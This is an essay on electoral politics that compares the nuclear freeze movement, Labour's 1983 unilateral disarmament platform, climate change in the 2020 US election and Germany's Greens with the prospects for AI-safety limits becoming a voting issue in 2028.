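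China came up mainly as a reason not to regulate AI. Leading the Future said it wanted a national framework that would help America "win the race against China." In Michigan's Democratic Senate primary, Representative Haley Stevens stressed competition with China (Gibbons, 2026, *Abdul El-Sayed calls for public ownership of AI*). Her opponent Abdul El-Sayed had by then proposed a binding treaty on computing power and a safety dialogue modeled on Cold War nuclear verification (Abdul for U.S. Senate, 2026, *First, Do No Harm*). He beat Stevens in August, but Israel was a much larger issue in that contest, so the result is a poor guide to how Democrats would judge a presidential candidate who wanted such a treaty.

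## Nuclear weapons and climate change in earlier national elections

Nuclear war and climate change, like AI, are vast, uncertain dangers that no one country can control. In the early 1980s, roughly three in four Americans wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze their nuclear arsenals together, but in 1984 voters re-elected Ronald Reagan, who opposed the idea. Concern about climate change may have decided the 2020 US presidential election, although few voters called it their top issue.

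### Johnson and Goldwater in 1964

Lyndon Johnson's campaign treated nuclear war as a question of temperament. His Republican opponent, Barry Goldwater, had voted against the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests and wanted NATO's commander to have more authority to use small nuclear weapons. Johnson's most famous advertisement cut from a girl counting daisy petals to a countdown and a mushroom cloud. It was purely a valence appeal about whom to trust with the weapons, and it proposed no policy.

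In 1964, voters trusted the Democrats more than the Republicans to keep the peace, by 38 to 12 percent, according to *Politics and Elections*, and Johnson won 61 percent of the vote and 44 states. But the economy was growing, John F. Kennedy had been assassinated less than a year earlier, and Goldwater had voted against the Civil Rights Act. In RePass's data, few people named relations with Communist countries as the nation's main problem. Fear of war probably increased Johnson's margin rather than deciding the election.

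### The nuclear freeze

In April 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Some peace groups wanted the United States to stop alone. Forsberg argued that each country could check the other's compliance by existing means. *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti nuclear movement* explains that she thought no major disarmament effort could succeed without middle-of-the-road citizens.

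A freeze on nuclear weapons appealed to Ronald Reagan's voters from the start. In November 1980, activists put the proposal on the ballot in part of western Massachusetts, and it passed in 30 of the 33 communities that Reagan carried, according to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*. Reagan then began a large arms buildup, and members of his administration suggested that the United States could fight and win a nuclear war. Support for the freeze spread quickly, and in June 1982 nearly a million people rallied for it in New York's Central Park.

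That month, a New York Times/CBS poll found that 72 percent of Americans supported a freeze at existing levels. Only 30 percent would support one that gave the Soviets an advantage, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage* (1982). So more than half of the freeze's supporters wanted it only if it didn't favor the Soviets. Politico found a similar limit in September 2026, when Americans split on whether to slow AI development if it meant falling behind other countries.

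### The votes of 1982

Wisconsin voters approved a nuclear freeze measure in September 1982. In November the question was on the ballot in nine more states, Washington, D.C., and dozens of cities and counties. Eight of the nine states approved it. The average margin where it passed was 60 to 40, according to *Nuclear freeze referendum OK'd in eight states* (Jagoda, 1982). Maar estimates that more than a third of the national electorate voted on the question.

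| State | Vote in favor | What the measure supported |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 66% | A mutual freeze, with the savings going to human services and tax cuts |
| Oregon | 60% | A mutual freeze |
| Rhode Island | 59% | An immediate, mutual and verifiable freeze |
| California | 52% | A letter from the governor urging a mutual halt that both sides could check |
| Arizona | Rejected | A similar letter, and a "Peace Sunday" each May |

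The promise of tax cuts, which appears in Ballotpedia's *New Jersey Public Question No. 1 (1982)*, may have helped the freeze measure in New Jersey. California's campaign was harder fought. Supporters spent about $2 million on advertising, while the actor Charlton Heston warned in a commercial that the Soviets would cheat and that nobody could verify a freeze. The measure won by 52.3 to 47.7 percent, according to UC Law SF (1982). The White House worked with local opponents in every state that voted.

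These measures only advised the federal government, so voting yes had fewer practical consequences for voters than banning data centers from their own town. Many supporters of the freeze also voted for candidates who opposed it. Californians approved the freeze on the same day they elected Pete Wilson, a Republican who opposed it, to the Senate. His Democratic opponent, Governor Jerry Brown, supported the freeze but received only about 45 percent of the vote. Republicans who oppose data centers but vote for Republican candidates are doing much the same thing.

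Politicians found it easy to support a nuclear freeze without acting on it. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution that left the American and Soviet governments to decide when and how to stop. A week later, Congress authorized money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. Maar argues that the campaign's popularity hurt it, because politicians borrowed its language and weakened its demand.

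### Fear without action

*Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies of people's views on nuclear war. The typical American considered nuclear war fairly unlikely within ten years but did not expect to survive one. People in Pittsburgh, on average, put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three. Most people still seldom worried about it. In polls, 77 percent favored a mutual nuclear freeze, but most people took no other action.

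In November 1983, nearly 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, which gave researchers an unusual chance to study the effect of a vivid warning. In the following weeks, people thought more about nuclear war, whether or not they had seen the film. Multiple studies found no measurable change in their views on arms control or defense spending.

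Fiske found that antinuclear activists' opinions were only somewhat stronger than other people's. Activists stood out mainly because they thought about the subject often and believed citizens could help prevent a war. This may also explain why most voters who expect AI to cause human extinction rank other issues higher. Someone who sees no way to affect the outcome has little reason to vote on it, even after seeing a frightening campaign advertisement.

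### Reagan's landslide over Mondale

By 1984 Reagan had an answer to the proposed nuclear freeze. In March 1983 he had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shield the country from missiles, which let him promise safety from nuclear war without halting the production of nuclear weapons. That September the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, which deepened Americans' distrust of Moscow.

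Walter Mondale, the Democratic nominee, called for negotiations on "a mutual, verifiable nuclear freeze" in his statement in *Arms Control and the 1984 Election*, but he gave the idea one sentence in a five-step plan. He also wanted new Trident submarines, the Stealth bomber and a growing defense budget. He attacked weapons in space in his television advertising. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, describes Mondale as championing the freeze, while Maar blames him for failing to make arms control a defining issue, which fits Mondale's statement better.

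Voters were still thinking about nuclear weapons in 1984, when Reagan won 49 states and beat Mondale by 18 points. Asked to name the country's most important problems in their own words, 16 percent of Americans mentioned disarmament and 12 percent nuclear war, according to the American National Election Studies' *Overview of the 1984 National Election Studies*. The top two answers were government spending, at 36 percent, and unemployment, at 29 percent. In the 2026 New York Times/Siena poll, fewer than 0.5 percent named AI or data centers. The numbers are hard to compare because the 1984 respondents could give several answers, but that can't explain such a large gap.

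Time's *Election '84* reports that about one voter in five named military spending as the main factor in their vote, and 61 percent of them chose Mondale. Leadership was the deciding issue for 28 percent, and 83 percent of them chose Reagan. If the rest of each group chose the other major candidate, the military spending voters cut Reagan's national margin by about 4.4 points (0.20 × 22) and the leadership voters added about 18.5 points (0.28 × 66). These figures don't show that the issues caused the votes, since many people who disliked military spending were already Democrats. Military spending is also a broader subject than a nuclear freeze.

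Mondale's and Reagan's voters differed on policy toward the Soviet Union. Among Mondale's voters, 56 percent wanted more cooperation with Moscow, compared with 23 percent of Reagan's, while 52 percent of Reagan's voters wanted a tougher policy. The Democrats and independents who voted for Reagan were much closer to the Republicans, with 26 percent wanting more cooperation and 49 percent a tougher policy. Some may have left the Democrats because they wanted a tougher policy, or may have adopted Reagan's view after choosing him for other reasons.

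Aldrich and his colleagues found that foreign policy attitudes did affect votes in 1984, but such attitudes would have won votes for Reagan as well as Mondale. Peffley and Hurwitz offer some support for this in *Report on Foreign Policy Items, 1987 Pilot Study*. In their earlier local surveys, people with a more militaristic outlook were more likely to approve of Reagan, even after accounting for party, ideology and views on the economy. In a national sample in 1987, the link was only indirect. Both results are about approval of Reagan, not votes.

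Voters also saw Reagan as the stronger leader. In the 1984 study, 71 percent said "provides strong leadership" described him well, compared with 49 percent for Mondale. The economy was booming, and Mondale had promised to raise taxes. The nuclear issue may have won Mondale some votes, but he would have needed far more to overcome these disadvantages.

### A change of policy without a change of president

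Wittner argues that the antinuclear movement changed what Reagan did in office. Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, told Wittner that the White House had considered the nuclear freeze movement a serious threat to the 1984 campaign and had sent officials around the country to argue against it. Richard Wirthlin, who drafted the re-election plan, recalled that strategists considered the fear of nuclear war "a huge vulnerability." In January 1984 Reagan gave a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union, and in September he welcomed its foreign minister to the White House.

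Congress also put pressure on Reagan by funding only 50 of the 200 MX missiles he wanted. McFarlane said that getting money for weapons required a credible arms control policy. In 1981 Reagan had proposed that both sides give up medium-range missiles in Europe. Some of his officials expected Moscow to refuse, and one joked to a European activist that they had taken the idea from the protesters' banners. In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty that eliminated these missiles.

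Reagan's vice president and successor, George H. W. Bush, credited "peace through strength" instead. Some historians emphasize Reagan's own hatred of nuclear weapons, which predated the campaign. *To the Center*, a history of the Cold War in 1984, combines the explanations and describes advisers who saw that Reagan would need a second term to reduce nuclear arms. Public pressure almost certainly softened his language and made it harder for him to abandon negotiations. The treaty also depended on Gorbachev, whom American voters had no role in choosing.

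The freeze never happened. A movement for limits on superintelligence could similarly push an incumbent into talks with Beijing but fail to get the limits. In 2026 Trump opened such talks without agreeing to any limits.

### Britain's Labour Party in 1983

In Britain's June 1983 election, Labour, led by Michael Foot, promised to give up the country's nuclear weapons whatever other countries did, while Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives promised to keep them. A month before the vote, 72 percent of poll respondents opposed giving them up while other countries kept theirs, and 19 percent were in favor, according to Ipsos' *Nuclear weapons and disarmament*.

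Labour's share of the vote fell from 36.9 percent in 1979 to 28.3 percent in 1983. *British defence policy* (2009) cites a poll in which defense ranked second to unemployment as an influence on votes, and reports that the Conservatives led Labour by 54 points on keeping nuclear arms. Research on how individuals voted also suggests that Labour lost a considerable number of votes overall because of its position on nuclear arms. The party might have lost fewer by stressing a more popular complaint, that Britain did not control the American nuclear weapons on its soil.

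The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) calls it a myth that Labour's disarmament policy caused its 1983 defeat. Labour had other problems. Britain had won the Falklands War a year earlier, and Ipsos' *1983 and All That* estimates that new constituency boundaries took nine seats from Labour and gave the Conservatives 21 before anyone voted. An alliance of the Liberals and the new Social Democratic Party also split the opposition. But disarmament was one reason that Labour politicians had left to found the Social Democrats, so the policy was partly responsible for the split. CND is probably right that Labour would have lost anyway.

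Labour's defeat under Foot is clearer evidence of the electoral risk of unilateral limits than Mondale's is of the risk of mutual ones. A candidate who wants the United States to halt AI development whatever China does would be closer to Foot, while one who would halt only if China does would be closer to Mondale, who was unpopular even though the freeze he supported was popular.

### Climate change in the 2016 and 2020 elections

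In *Climate change opinion and recent presidential elections*, Burgess, Suarez, Dancer and colleagues tried to measure how much climate change affected voting in the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. They used surveys by the nonpartisan Voter Study Group, a standard statistical model and a machine learning model to estimate how people's opinions and demographics affected their votes. They then estimated how the country would have voted in 2020 if climate opinion had had no effect, or if concern about climate change had stayed at its 2016 level.

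*Climate concerns are driving small but pivotal shifts in voting choices* (Anthropocene Magazine, 2024) reports that the national margin moved at least 3 points toward the Republicans in both cases. Joe Biden won by 4.5 points nationally in 2020, but by less than 1 point in the states that decided the Electoral College. A simulation showed that a 3-point shift would probably have re-elected Donald Trump.

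In an article for the University of Colorado Boulder (2024), the researchers acknowledge that their analysis can't directly explain how climate change could have mattered so much when few voters ranked it first. One likely reason is that in a close race, an issue can decide the result by moving a few voters who rank it third or fourth. The Jerusalem Post quotes the researchers' finding that Biden led by 72 points among independents who called climate change very important.

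Voters' opinions on climate change are very hard to separate from their party. In 2020, 67 percent of voters rated climate change somewhat or very important, and 77 percent of those supported Biden. Those Biden supporters made up about 52 percent of all voters, roughly his entire share of the national vote, so nearly everyone who voted for him must have rated the issue important. Many would have supported any Democrat, and some may have taken their view of the climate from the party.

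The models can control for party identification, but climate concern also correlates with attitudes that surveys measure less well, such as trust in scientists. Those attitudes could have strongly affected votes during a pandemic, and their influence could appear in a model as an effect of climate concern. The true effect may therefore have been smaller than 3 points. Even 1 point could have mattered in 2020, but Democrats lost in 2024 despite any advantage the issue gave them.

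Rankings may also understate concern about future dangers. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, note that few people name global warming when pollsters ask about the most important problem facing the country today, but many more do when asked about the most serious problem facing the world in the future if nobody acts. Pollsters might find more people worried about AI if they asked a similar question, but those people would still vote based on current prices.

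### The Greens in Germany

A small group of committed voters can win more in a parliamentary system with proportional representation. Germany's Greens grew out of the environmental, antinuclear and peace movements and first entered the national parliament in 1983, with 5.6 percent of the vote. From 1998 to 2005 they were the Social Democrats' junior partner in a government that expanded renewable energy and agreed to close the country's nuclear power plants. In 2021 they won nearly 15 percent and joined another coalition, in which a Green minister was responsible for the economy and climate policy.

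Germany's Greens have never won the chancellorship. They led some polls in the spring of 2021 but finished third, even though floods killed more than 180 people in the country two months before the vote. Their candidate's mistakes explain part of the decline, but even such a visible disaster evidently did not offset them. After a backlash against a law on replacing gas and oil heating, the party fell to 11.6 percent of the vote in 2025 and left the government.

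If a German party won 3 percent of the vote because of its position on AI, it would normally miss the 5 percent threshold for seats. In the Netherlands, which has 150 seats and no such threshold, the same share would win about four. In an American presidential election it would win nothing, so people who vote based on AI have to influence one of the two main parties.

### How the two dangers compare with AI

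| | Nuclear weapons, early 1980s | Climate change, 2020 | AI existential risk, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but no nuclear war since | Heat, fires and floods, with disputes about the cause of each | No catastrophe; visible harms are mostly of other kinds |
| Party division | Broad support for a mutual freeze, but nominees disagreed | Wide, with Democrats more trusted | Growing, but few trust either party |
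| Rival power | Soviet consent essential | Many countries must act, including China | Chinese consent needed for lasting limits |
| Organized interests | Arms makers and the military against churches, doctors and peace groups | Fossil fuel companies against environmental groups and clean energy firms | AI companies and investors against safety groups, some with AI money |
| Time horizon | Any day, or never | Decades, with harm already under way | Disputed, from a few years to never |

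For the public, the largest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is that the harm from nuclear weapons has been visible. Nobody in 1984 needed to explain how a nuclear weapon could destroy a city. The danger from superintelligence has to be argued for, and people who like their chatbots may find it hard to believe. Climate change is a better parallel in this respect, but it gives repeated small-scale warnings, and a loss of control over AI might not.

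Democrats have a large advantage over Republicans in public trust on climate change, but not on AI. Burgess and his colleagues cite a survey in which Democrats led by 26 points on who could be trusted with climate change. In the AP-NORC poll on AI, Democrats led by only 2 points, though the gap could change quickly if the two nominees in 2028 disagree about superintelligence.

Limiting AI is more like limiting nuclear weapons than cutting emissions because it requires a rival's consent. A country that cuts its emissions alone still reduces the total, whereas stopping work on superintelligence alone removes one source of danger but may let a rival build it first. Support for a nuclear freeze fell by 42 points when pollsters mentioned a Soviet advantage, so support for an AI agreement would depend heavily on whether voters believed it was equal and enforceable.

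A halt to AI development may be harder to enforce than a nuclear freeze. Satellites could photograph missile silos, but opponents of the freeze still told Californians that verification was impossible. Inspectors can find a large data center, but they would also need to know what its computers were doing. The two superpowers had enough nuclear weapons to deter each other, so a freeze would have left each able to retaliate. A halt to AI development could lock in one country's lead, and the country behind would have less reason to sign.

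Governments bought nuclear weapons, so a freeze could have saved taxpayers money. Private companies build AI, which millions of people use every day, so under a strict limit voters could miss out on better products and jobs in the industry. In this respect climate policy is the closer comparison, as the German heating law shows. How much voters would lose would depend on the policy, since a ban on superintelligence could still allow existing chatbots.

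Time is the most serious problem for anyone hoping to repeat the freeze movement's partial success. More than seven years and two presidential elections passed between Forsberg's proposal and the treaty on medium-range missiles. Voters who expect superintelligence within a few years may have only the 2028 election to influence the president who would have to deal with it.
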